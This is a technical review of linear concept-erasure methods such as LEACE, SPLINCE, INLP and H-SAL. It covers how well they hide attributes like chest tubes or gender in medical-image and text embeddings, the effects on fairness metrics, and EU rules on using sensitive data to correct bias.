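LEACE lowered the linear diagnosis probe's AUROC by 0.176, and 73% of that drop came from comparisons between patients with a tube and patients without one. The probe's AUROC for distinguishing patients with a treated pneumothorax from patients with neither a pneumothorax nor a tube fell from about 0.95 to 0.61. A neural network's overall AUROC for the diagnosis fell by only 0.021, so LEACE had mostly made the diagnosis harder for linear models to detect rather than removing it.

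### Audits that miss the leak

A hospital that ran the usual checks on the LEACE embeddings would have approved them. A linear probe for the tube scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data, as LEACE guarantees.

The other common check compares an attack's AUROC with the AUROC from the diagnosis alone. Guessing "tube" for everyone with a pneumothorax gives ½ + 0.77/2, or 0.886. If the embeddings contained no information about tubes beyond the diagnosis, no attack could beat this figure, so a higher score proves conditional leakage, but a lower score doesn't rule it out. The LEACE embeddings passed this check because the attack on them reached only 0.804. Among patients with the same diagnosis, however, the AUROC was 0.771, while attacks trained on shuffled tube labels almost never exceeded 0.578.

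The check fails because erasure mainly disrupts comparisons between patients with different diagnoses. When the association is this strong, those comparisons make up at least 77% of the total and can hide good performance on the rest. The check would also rank the two erasers misleadingly, because task-conditional LEACE appears to leak more over all patients, at 0.857, although the two are practically equal within diagnosis groups.

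Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026) relied on a comparison of this kind in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*. Their system transmits compressed features and applies a separate LEACE map for each task label, using the predicted label to choose the map. The maps are refitted every five training epochs. On CelebA, with smiling as the task and sex as the attribute, a neural network attacker guessed sex with 54.8% accuracy, compared with 58.0% for the best guess from the smile label. They concluded that the features revealed no more than the task prediction does. That doesn't follow, because the attacker did not have the label and its accuracy was measured over smiling and unsmiling faces together.

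A better audit gives the attacker the task label and reports the AUROC separately for each label group, since an average near chance can hide a group in which the attacker still predicts the attribute well. It should also include nonlinear attackers.

### Task-conditional LEACE

He and colleagues address this by changing what the eraser sets to zero. Task-conditional LEACE whitens the representations, projects out the directions of both c₀ and c₁, and then unwhitens. This is ordinary LEACE with two attribute columns instead of one. The first column contains Z − ρ₁ for people with the disease and zero for everyone else. The second contains Z − ρ₀ for people without the disease and zero for people with it.

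On the fitting data, no linear model can then beat a constant guess about the attribute within either label group. The covariance that remains over the whole population is

Cov(x′, Z) = (ρ₁ − ρ₀) Cov(x′, Y),

where x′ is the erased representation. This is exactly the amount that the diagnosis accounts for. In the idealized layer, all that survives is Y.

Only fitting the map requires the task and attribute labels, because everyone gets the same map. This is simpler than choosing a map by predicted label. The label term in Metadata Normalization has a similar purpose, but that method requires each new person's attribute.

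Task-conditional LEACE raised the linear diagnosis probe's score to 0.865, recovering 76% of the performance lost to LEACE. Part of this gain could have come from the probe using the tube as a clue to the diagnosis. But the probe also improved on patients without tubes, from 0.808 to 0.854, so the tube can't explain the whole gain.

Privacy did not improve. The conditional AUROC was 0.767 instead of 0.771, a difference well within the margin of error, and a neural network could still detect the tube. With two other image networks, the conditional AUROC was slightly higher than after LEACE, by 0.025 and 0.023.

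Even the linear attacker did slightly better within diagnosis groups after task-conditional LEACE, at 0.624 compared with 0.606, probably because the method had to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions from only about 100 images with a tube but no pneumothorax. When the team fitted the erasers on the same embeddings it released, task-conditional LEACE reduced the linear attacker's scores to 0.502 and 0.483 in the two diagnosis groups, compared with 0.564 and 0.530 for LEACE. The neural network attacker's score also fell further, to 0.655 compared with 0.740 for LEACE. A hospital that releases one fixed, fully labeled collection could fit its eraser this way.

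### Residualization can make the leak worse

Residualization did much worse than either eraser. He and colleagues applied Weber and colleagues' method to the same X-rays, then tried to recover the protected attribute from the results with a neural network that was also given the diagnosis.

| Network | Conditional AUROC, original | After residualization | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | 0.877 | 0.944 | 0.067 |
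| DINOv2 | 0.814 | 0.880 | 0.066 |
| BiomedCLIP | 0.803 | 0.946 | 0.142 |

Residualization can add information about the tube to a unit that encodes only the diagnosis, with 1 for a pneumothorax and 0 otherwise. Before the correction, patients with the same diagnosis have the same value whether or not they have a tube. Residualization subtracts 0.88 from the value for patients with a tube and 0.11 from the value for the others. A pneumothorax patient with a tube then has a value of 0.12 and one without a tube has 0.89, so the unit now distinguishes them perfectly.

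The linear probes that Weber and colleagues ran on all patients together could not have detected this effect. Still, the comparison is an exploratory analysis of one attribute with an unusually strong link to the diagnosis. The shift is proportional to the difference in disease rates, so if 12% of one group and 10% of another have a disease, the shift is only 0.02d. This mechanism should usually do much less damage when the attribute is sex or race.

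### Eighty-five pairs of facial attributes

The difference in rates was 0.77 for chest tubes, and it ranged from 0 to 0.68 across the 85 pairs of task and attribute that He and colleagues took from CelebA. That range can show how the problem depends on the strength of the association, which is impossible with a single pair.

LEACE hardly changed conditional leakage. The conditional AUROC still averaged 0.860 to 0.900 depending on the network, and 91.5% to 97.3% of the original advantage over guessing remained. Most of the remaining leakage was nonlinear. For one network, CLIP, a logistic regression given the task label reached an AUROC of only 0.579.

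For most pairs, the choice between the two audits made little difference. The AUROC over everyone was higher than the conditional AUROC by about 0.003 on average, and by 0.008 to 0.010 in the third of pairs with the strongest associations.

The hypothesis that failed was about the main benefit of task-conditional LEACE. The team had predicted that, averaged over all pairs, it would reduce the linear probe's losses on comparisons between people who differ in the attribute. These losses fell from 0.011–0.014 to 0.004–0.007, but after correction for testing twelve hypotheses, the p-values were 0.056 to 0.109, which missed the threshold the team had set in advance.

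The breakdown by strength of association suggests why. Task-conditional LEACE removed about two thirds of the loss in the most strongly associated third, but did slightly worse than LEACE in the most weakly associated third, probably because it removes two directions instead of one. This breakdown was descriptive, but it fits both the theory and the X-ray results.

Before using LEACE, a custodian can estimate how much it will lower the linear probe's AUROC. The calculation starts from the probe's AUROC within each attribute group and applies the shift of −0.77d, or its equivalent for other data, assuming bell-shaped scores. The average error of these estimates was about 0.003 for the CelebA pairs. For the X-rays, the predicted loss from comparisons across tube status was 0.146, and the actual loss was 0.128.

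### Preserving covariance with the label

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, kept the global target and tried to protect the task in another way. Their method, SPLINCE, looks for the matrix P that changes the representations least while satisfying two conditions:

P·Cov(x, Z) = 0 and P·Cov(x, Y) = Cov(x, Y).

A linear edit may be required to meet two conditions. It must achieve linear guardedness, which means that no linear predictor can predict the protected attribute from the edited representation better than a constant can. It must also preserve every unit's covariance with the task label. Both conditions can hold only if the vector of the units' covariances with the attribute and the vector of their covariances with the task label point in different directions.

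Like LEACE, SPLINCE whitens the data, projects and unwhitens:

P = Σ^(1/2) V(UᵀV)⁻¹Uᵀ Σ^(−1/2).

The columns of U form an orthonormal basis for the space orthogonal to the whitened attribute covariance. The columns of V form an orthonormal basis for the range of the projection, which contains the whitened label covariance and every direction orthogonal to both covariances. Setting V equal to U gives LEACE.

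In the two-unit layer used earlier to compare erasers, group A is at (−2, −1) and (0, 1), group B is at (0, −1) and (2, 1), and LEACE replaces each point (x₁, x₂) with (x₂, x₂). Suppose everyone except the person at (−2, −1) has the disease. The units' covariances with the disease label are then ½ and ¼, and LEACE lowers the first to ¼. SPLINCE replaces each point with (2x₂, x₂), which keeps the first covariance at ½, but its mean squared change is 2, compared with 1 for LEACE.

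Both outputs depend only on x₂, so SPLINCE adds no information here and only makes the surviving signal larger. A linear classifier retrained on the SPLINCE output can halve its weight on the first unit and make the same predictions as before. Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that if two projections send the same directions to zero, an invertible linear map converts one output into the other. Linear models retrained on the two outputs without regularization therefore make identical predictions, provided the loss has a unique minimum. On the chest X-rays, He and colleagues found that SPLINCE and LEACE differed by at most 0.009 for retrained linear attackers.

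Scale starts to matter when training penalizes large weights, because a weaker signal needs a larger weight. To test this, Holstege and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize professors from biographies after removing gender. They varied how often being a professor coincided with being male in the training data, and tested on data without that correlation. When the two labels agreed for 90% of people, LEACE kept 7% of the squared length of the profession label's covariance vector. SPLINCE kept all of it and gave higher accuracy, but this advantage disappeared as they weakened the penalty. SPLINCE also had no advantage on the full dataset of 28 professions, where both methods gave 81.6% accuracy after retraining.

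Scale matters most when nobody retrains the later weights, as is usual with language models. In one experiment, Llama models continued sentences such as "the plumber wanted that", and the team measured what made "he" more likely than "she". Before erasure, a one-point rise in a profession's male-stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.6 to 4.0. All three methods in the table reduced this multiplier to between 0.79 and 0.88, slightly below 1, the value at which the stereotype has no effect. The table gives the corresponding multiplier for factual gender (the difference between "waiter" and "waitress"), which the team wanted to keep.

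| Model | Before | SAL | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.7 | 5.9 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.2 | 4.8 | 16.3 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.0 | 3.5 | 7.7 | 13.4 |

SPLINCE always kept more of the factual signal than LEACE, but in two models it raised the multiplier by more than half. Applying it to the last nine layers of the smallest model raised the multiplier to 78, so preserving a covariance does not guarantee that the model's behavior is preserved. In a second test of working out which profession a pronoun refers to, SPLINCE helped most in two of the three models, but applying it to more layers lowered its accuracy.

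SPLINCE also has conditional leakage when the label and attribute are associated. Because it keeps the linear task signal by design, the law of total covariance implies that linear information about the attribute remains within at least one label group.

### When the probe learns the task instead

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) analyzes a further problem with methods that use a classifier to find the attribute. The classifier may rely partly on task features, even when the attribute's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy.

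Suppose one unit encodes gender and another encodes profession. Two women are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and two men are at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The first unit alone separates women from men, with the nearest points at a distance of 1 from the boundary. A support vector machine can increase this distance to 1.41 by giving both units equal weight, because profession agrees with gender for the two people nearest the first boundary.

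INLP then removes the direction (1, 1), which moves the four people to (0, 0), (2, −2), (0, 0) and (−2, 2). A frozen classifier that used only the second unit could previously identify everyone's profession, but it now receives 0 as input for two of the four people. Worse, the second unit is now half the difference between profession and gender, so a classifier that ignored gender now depends on it. A second round of INLP would move all four people to (0, 0).

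Mean projection would do no damage in this example, because profession is evenly split within each gender and the gap between the gender means lies entirely along the first unit. With an uneven split, the gap would also include a profession component, which the last term of the law of total covariance measures.

Kumar and colleagues tested INLP on real text, starting with classifiers that did not use the unwanted attribute because all their training examples had the same value of it. A sound removal method should leave such a classifier unchanged. On a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, the attribute was the presence of negation words, and INLP reduced the classifier to guessing at every level of correlation between the label and the attribute except zero. On two collections of tweets, with gender and race as the attributes, accuracy fell below 60% whenever the label and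 the attribute were correlated.

Stopping INLP early can still leave the classifier more sensitive to the protected attribute. In a synthetic dataset where label and attribute agreed 80% of the time, by the round in which task accuracy first dropped, changing the attribute in the text moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP began.

These results also undermine the reasoning behind amnesic probing, since task accuracy can drop after INLP even if the model never used the removed property. Kumar and colleagues found a related ambiguity in adversarial training, where a network is trained to lower a probe's accuracy while it learns the task. The classifiers still relied on the attribute even though the probe's accuracy had stopped falling at about the level that the task label alone would allow, which is the level expected after complete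 removal.

### Choosing a target

The conditional target fits best when embeddings are shared for a specific diagnosis. Recipients are allowed to learn the diagnosis and whatever follows from it, so hiding those inferences from linear models reduces accuracy for little benefit. If the attribute is only weakly associated with the diagnosis, ordinary LEACE barely reduces accuracy and needs fewer labels. If recipients must not be able to infer the attribute even through the diagnosis, no method can keep the diagnosis fully usable, so the hospital has to accept lower accuracy or restrict access to the data.

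For decisions about people, the choice depends on why the label and the attribute are associated. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish the qualities a decision should depend on from the measurements used in their place. A college may care about an applicant's potential but can only see grades and test scores. Under one worldview, "what you see is what you get", the measurements are essentially accurate. Under another, "we're all equal", the groups have similar underlying abilities, so differences in the measurements reflect bias. Data alone can't show which is right, because nobody observes the underlying qualities directly.

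Under the first worldview, the conditional target is the better choice because it leaves real differences between groups in place. Under the second, the global target is better because a task label shaped by past discrimination is a poor standard for deciding what information to keep. For example, if a company's past hiring decisions favored men, equalizing the representations of men and women only among people who received the same decision would preserve that preference.

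In medicine the conditional target is often easier to defend because disease rates differ between groups, and He and colleagues suggest that erasing race or sex globally would suppress those differences too. But *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023) points out that the conditional target, taken to its limit, would leave the model unable to tell images of men from images of women with the same disease status, and so unable to use any anatomical differences that help in reading them.

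## Whether decisions become fairer

*LEACE* proves that a representation is linearly guarded if and only if every linear score that a model computes from it has the same average in each group. The paper calls this equality of averages statistical parity.

That name can mislead, because many people use it for demographic parity, which means equal rates of positive decisions. Equal mean scores are enough to equalize average outcomes when the score directly determines how much each person receives. For example, a lender that made each loan proportional to a linear score would offer both groups the same amount on average. But most decisions apply a cut-off, and groups with equal averages can have very different shares above it.

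In the four-person example, a cut-off of 1.5 on the corrected values selected half of group B and nobody in group A. The table shows the same effect for large groups whose scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in group A and 2 in group B.

| Cut-off | Selected in A | Selected in B |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 84% | 69% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 16% | 31% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 16% |
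| 3 | 0.1% | 6.7% |

The group with the wider spread is selected more often when selection is strict and less often when it is lenient. At a cut-off of 3, group B's selection rate is about 50 times group A's. An employer could fix this by dividing each group's scores by that group's standard deviation, but would need to know every candidate's group.

Removal can also create a gap between groups in the true positive rate, which is the share of sick people that the test finds. Suppose again that everyone in the four-person example except the A person at 1 has the disease. On the original values of 1, 3, 3 and 7, a cut-off of 2 flags all three sick people and nobody else. Residualization moves the sick A person from 3 to 1 and the two sick B people from 3 and 7 to −2 and 2. A cut-off between −2 and 1 then flags the sick A person but only one of the two B people, and a cut-off between 1 and 2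 flags one B person and misses the sick A person. Unless the test flags everyone or no one, the groups' true positive rates differ by 50 percentage points.

### Predicting occupations from biographies

The most common test of linear erasers uses the same online biographies as the leakage measurements. For *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 of them by searching web pages for lines that begin with a name followed by "is a" and one of 28 occupations. They inferred gender from the pronouns. A classifier has to predict each person's occupation from the biography without its first sentence. Recruiters might use such a classifier to find candidates, so a surgeon it misclassifies could miss out on a job.

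An occupation's true-positive-rate gap is the share of its women whom the classifier correctly identifies minus the share of its men. The simplest classifier, which uses only which words occur, correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but 11.6% of those it identified. The gaps usually favored the gender that was more common in an occupation. Across three kinds of classifier, the correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women was 0.82 to 0.86.

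Deleting first names and gendered words such as "she" and "mr" narrowed the gaps and hardly changed overall accuracy. But the correlation was still 0.71 to 0.74, and a network could identify gender from the remaining text with 68.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Words such as "husband" and "women" were among the clues. Deleting every such word would be impractical, which is a good reason to try removing gender from the representation instead.

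Later studies combine the 28 gaps by taking their root mean square, which gives large gaps more weight. The table gives this number in percentage points, before and after removal. The last column shows whether anyone retrained the occupation classifier on the corrected representations.

| Source | Method | Accuracy | Gap | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) | INLP, 300 rounds | 80.9% → 75.2% | 18.4 → 9.5 | retrained |
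| Ravfogel and colleagues (2022) | INLP, 100 directions | 79.1% → 71.9% | 14.5 → 9.9 | retrained |
| Ravfogel and colleagues (2022) | R-LACE, 1 direction | 79.1% → 78.9% | 14.5 → 10.9 | retrained |
| *LEACE* | LEACE | 79.3% → 77.3% | 19.8 → 8.4 | original |
| *LEACE* | LEACE | 79.3% → 78.1% | 19.8 → 15.8 | retrained |
| Holstege and colleagues | LEACE | – | 14.2 → 12.1 | original |
| Holstege and colleagues | LEACE | – | 14.2 → 13.1 | retrained |

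Two entries in the last column are partly interpretation. The 2020 paper describes retraining the last layer as part of its general procedure but doesn't mention it again for the biographies. *LEACE* describes fitting a classifier to the erased embeddings and then reports the result of refitting it, which makes sense only if the first result comes from the original classifier.

The gap narrowed in every row, so linear removal seems to help here. How much it helps is much less certain, because with the original classifier, LEACE cut the gap by 58% in one study and 15% in the other. The gaps before removal also differ between studies, so comparisons within a row are safer than between rows.

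In *LEACE*, retraining the classifier recovered 0.8 points of accuracy but nearly doubled the gender gap, from 8.4 to 15.8 points. The gap probably grew because LEACE equalizes the gender means only over all biographies together, so a retrained classifier can use the differences that remain within occupations. Switching to SAL or mean projection wouldn't help, because a classifier retrained without regularization makes the same predictions after any of the three methods.

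INLP's large reduction may be partly due to a different target. In each round, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained the gender classifier on people from a single, randomly chosen occupation, which is close to the conditional target. INLP still lowered accuracy by 5.7 points, and some of that loss was probably unnecessary because the method removed up to 300 directions from a 768-dimensional representation.

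Newer language models have the same problem. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) tested Llama-3.1 on a smaller version of the biographies, where the combined gap was 28.5 points. Three existing debiasing methods, none of them a linear eraser, left the gap between 25.9 and 28.9 points. The paper reports better results for its own method. The figures for the existing methods show only that the gap is hard to close by other means too.

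### Bias in embeddings and bias in applications

Early researchers often judged removal by its effect on the embeddings alone, assuming that an application built on less biased embeddings would also be less biased. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption across hundreds of trained models in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*.

One study measured bias in word embeddings with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which checks, for example, whether career words lie closer to male words and family words closer to female ones. It then used the embeddings for two tasks, working out whom a pronoun refers to and detecting hate speech. For the pronoun task, it compared performance on sentences that fit gender stereotypes and sentences that contradict them. For hate speech detection, it compared performance on messages aimed at different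 groups. To get a wide range of bias levels, the study made some embeddings less biased and others deliberately more biased.

No correlation held across all the conditions. For pronouns, there was a moderate positive correlation with word2vec embeddings and none with fastText embeddings. For English hate speech, the share of hateful messages that the detector caught correlated positively when the bias was changed by editing finished embeddings, and negatively when it was changed through the training text. For gender bias in Spanish hate speech, no condition gave a positive correlation.

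However, the two measurements often concerned different biases. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, point out that one WEAT test compares mathematics with the arts, while the pronoun task is about occupations. A correction could easily change one without the other. When they repeated the analysis with word lists taken from the task data, so that both measurements covered the same stereotypes, they found moderate to high correlations on the pronoun task but little or none for hate speech.

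An embedding measure of bias can look more reliable than it is when researchers test it against bias in applications using the same dataset for both. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) examined a measure that had correlated strongly with application bias under that condition. Computing the embedding measure on a different dataset removed almost all of the correlation (r² = 0.025). A low embedding score may therefore predict fair behavior in one narrow setting, but confirming this requires measuring the behavior. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes that the field increasingly treats bias as a family of measurements that depend on context.

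Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues did not test any linear erasers, so their results do not show that these methods fail. They left out methods that remove a gender direction because such methods leave words with much the same neighbors, and they therefore expected them to improve WEAT scores without changing the applications. Results for INLP partly support this expectation. After Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied INLP to word embeddings, gendered names were no longer significantly associated with stereotypical subjects in three association tests. But the correlation between a profession's original gender bias and the share of its neighbors that originally had the same bias fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

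The biographies provide more direct evidence because researchers measured both the representation and the decisions. Ravfogel and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT to predict occupations and then applied R-LACE. A linear probe's accuracy for gender fell from 96.9% to 54.6%, close to chance. The gap between men and women in occupation prediction fell only from 12.3 to 11.7 points, a drop smaller than the variation between training runs. The researchers concluded that the link between how well gender can be predicted and the size of the gap is not clear-cut.

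### The case for removal

Removal should help most when a classifier relies on an average difference between groups as a shortcut. Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) created this situation by training a classifier to tell happy tweets from sad ones. The protected attribute was whether the author's language resembled African American or Standard American English. They kept the two groups the same size but varied how unevenly each was split between happy and sad tweets. After applying INLP, they retrained the last layer.

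| Share of happy tweets in African American English | Accuracy | True-positive-rate gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% → 75% | 19 → 16 |
| 60% | 78% → 74% | 29 → 22 |
| 70% | 81% → 66% | 38 → 24 |
| 80% | 84% → 67% | 45 → 15 |

The largest reduction came where the shortcut was strongest. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable there, because dialect helped predict sentiment in those data. But the classifier trained on evenly divided tweets reached 76% without that help, so a fall to 67% suggests that INLP also removed useful information about sentiment. With a 60% split, the trade-off looks more reasonable.

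Removal can also reduce bias more than deleting words does. With biographies represented by averaged word embeddings, deleting names and pronouns left a correlation of 0.71 between each occupation's gap and its share of women. INLP lowered the correlation to 0.425 without deleting any names or pronouns. This suggests that a classifier used by an employer would reinforce existing imbalances less after INLP, though it would still reinforce them.

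These results and the hiring experiments, where editing every layer almost closed the race gaps, make a reasonable case for trying linear removal. It takes little compute and usually reduces accuracy only slightly when it removes one or two directions. Its effect on decisions is also easy to measure on new people whose group is known. If a retrained classifier has a wider gap than the original, a team can keep the original, though the original may be slightly less accurate than the retrained one, as it was with LEACE.

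### Fitting an eraser without attribute labels

Even linear erasure needs some people whose attribute is known, and many organizations have never collected race or are reluctant to store it.

*Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, June 2026) uses what people write about themselves instead of protected attributes. The data come from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users can add a short "About Me" text to their profile. This text may mention a job, a university or a native language, all of which can hint at protected attributes. The task is to predict whether other users scored an answer highly enough for it to count as helpful.

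Their method, H-SAL, is SAL with an embedding of the profile text in place of the attribute. If xᵢ represents a question and its answer, and hᵢ represents the profile of the person who wrote the answer, the method computes

Ω = (1/n) Σ xᵢhᵢᵀ.

When the data are centred, each entry of Ω is the covariance between one coordinate of the answer's representation and one coordinate of the profile's. As in SAL, a singular value decomposition gives the k directions to remove. Once fixed, the projection can be applied to new answers without a profile or an attribute label.

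Shao and colleagues tested this with three language models on four Stack Exchange sites. They put all of each user's answers in either the training data or the test data. Their gap covers both helpful and unhelpful answers, so it is closer to equalized odds than the measure for biographies. The table averages their results over the models and sites. H-SAL and the random control each removed 50 directions, while the number SAL removed depended on the attribute.

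| Attribute | Gap, no removal | Gap, random directions | Gap, SAL with labels | Gap, H-SAL | Accuracy lost, SAL | Accuracy lost, H-SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display name group | 5.9 | 5.3 | 4.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Gender | 6.2 | 6.5 | 6.3 | 5.7 | −0.1 | 1.6 |
| Country | 9.6 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Reputation | 9.8 | 9.2 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Engagement | 8.6 | 7.4 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

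For most attributes, H-SAL surprisingly matches or beats a method that uses the real labels on these averages. Shao and colleagues (2026) suggest that this is because a label is often a crude summary, while a profile contains many related clues that H-SAL can use together. The random control also rules out the possibility that removing any 50 directions would have had the same effect.

The largest improvements are for reputation and engagement, which measure a user's standing and activity on the site and are not protected attributes. For gender, which is protected, the gap barely changed with either method. On Stack Overflow, the programming site, H-SAL raised it from 0.3 to 1.5 points. The gender labels come from matching display names to a list of baby names, so they contain errors.

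H-SAL also lowers accuracy by more than it first appears, because guessing is already 50% accurate (half of the answers count as helpful) and the models were only 54% to 71% accurate before removal. In the test for country on the mathematics site, H-SAL lowered accuracy from 61.0% to 57.1%, removing more than a third of the model's advantage over guessing. A classifier that only guessed would have no gap, so the gap in this test may have shrunk partly because the classifier became weaker.

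In theory, H-SAL can miss the attribute completely. It works only if the profile text covaries with the same directions in the representation as the attribute does. Suppose a unit is 1 when either the author belongs to group B or the profile mentions a university, but not both, and 0 otherwise. If the groups are equally large and half of each mentions a university, the unit covaries with neither group membership nor university mentions, even though it depends on both. H-SAL therefore doesn't guarantee linear guardedness for the attribute, whereas SAL does when it uses the labels and removes enough directions.

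Shao and colleagues suggest two ways to choose how much to erase without attribute labels: look for a sharp drop in the singular values, or remove directions until accuracy on the task falls by some acceptable amount. Neither method shows whether the gap between groups has narrowed. Measuring that gap requires attribute labels, which Shao and colleagues used in their evaluation.

### Using sensitive data to correct bias in the EU

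Data-protection law may restrict the collection of such labels. European law limits the use of special categories of personal data, which include racial or ethnic origin, religion and health, but not sex or age. As an exception, Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act, in the version adopted in 2024, allows providers of high-risk AI systems, such as many of those used in hiring, to process these data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

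A provider may rely on this exception only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be effective enough. It must secure the data, limit who can access them, and record why it needed them. It may not pass them on to other parties, and it must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this provision with a broader one that would also cover other AI systems and the organizations that use them. The 2024 conditions may have changed, so it is worth checking the wording now in force before collecting labels.

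Under the 2024 conditions, linear erasure has a practical advantage over residualization, because a provider that has fitted an eraser can delete the individual labels and keep using the eraser. But after retraining the classifier or moving the system to a new population, the provider would need new labels to check whether the gap had returned.
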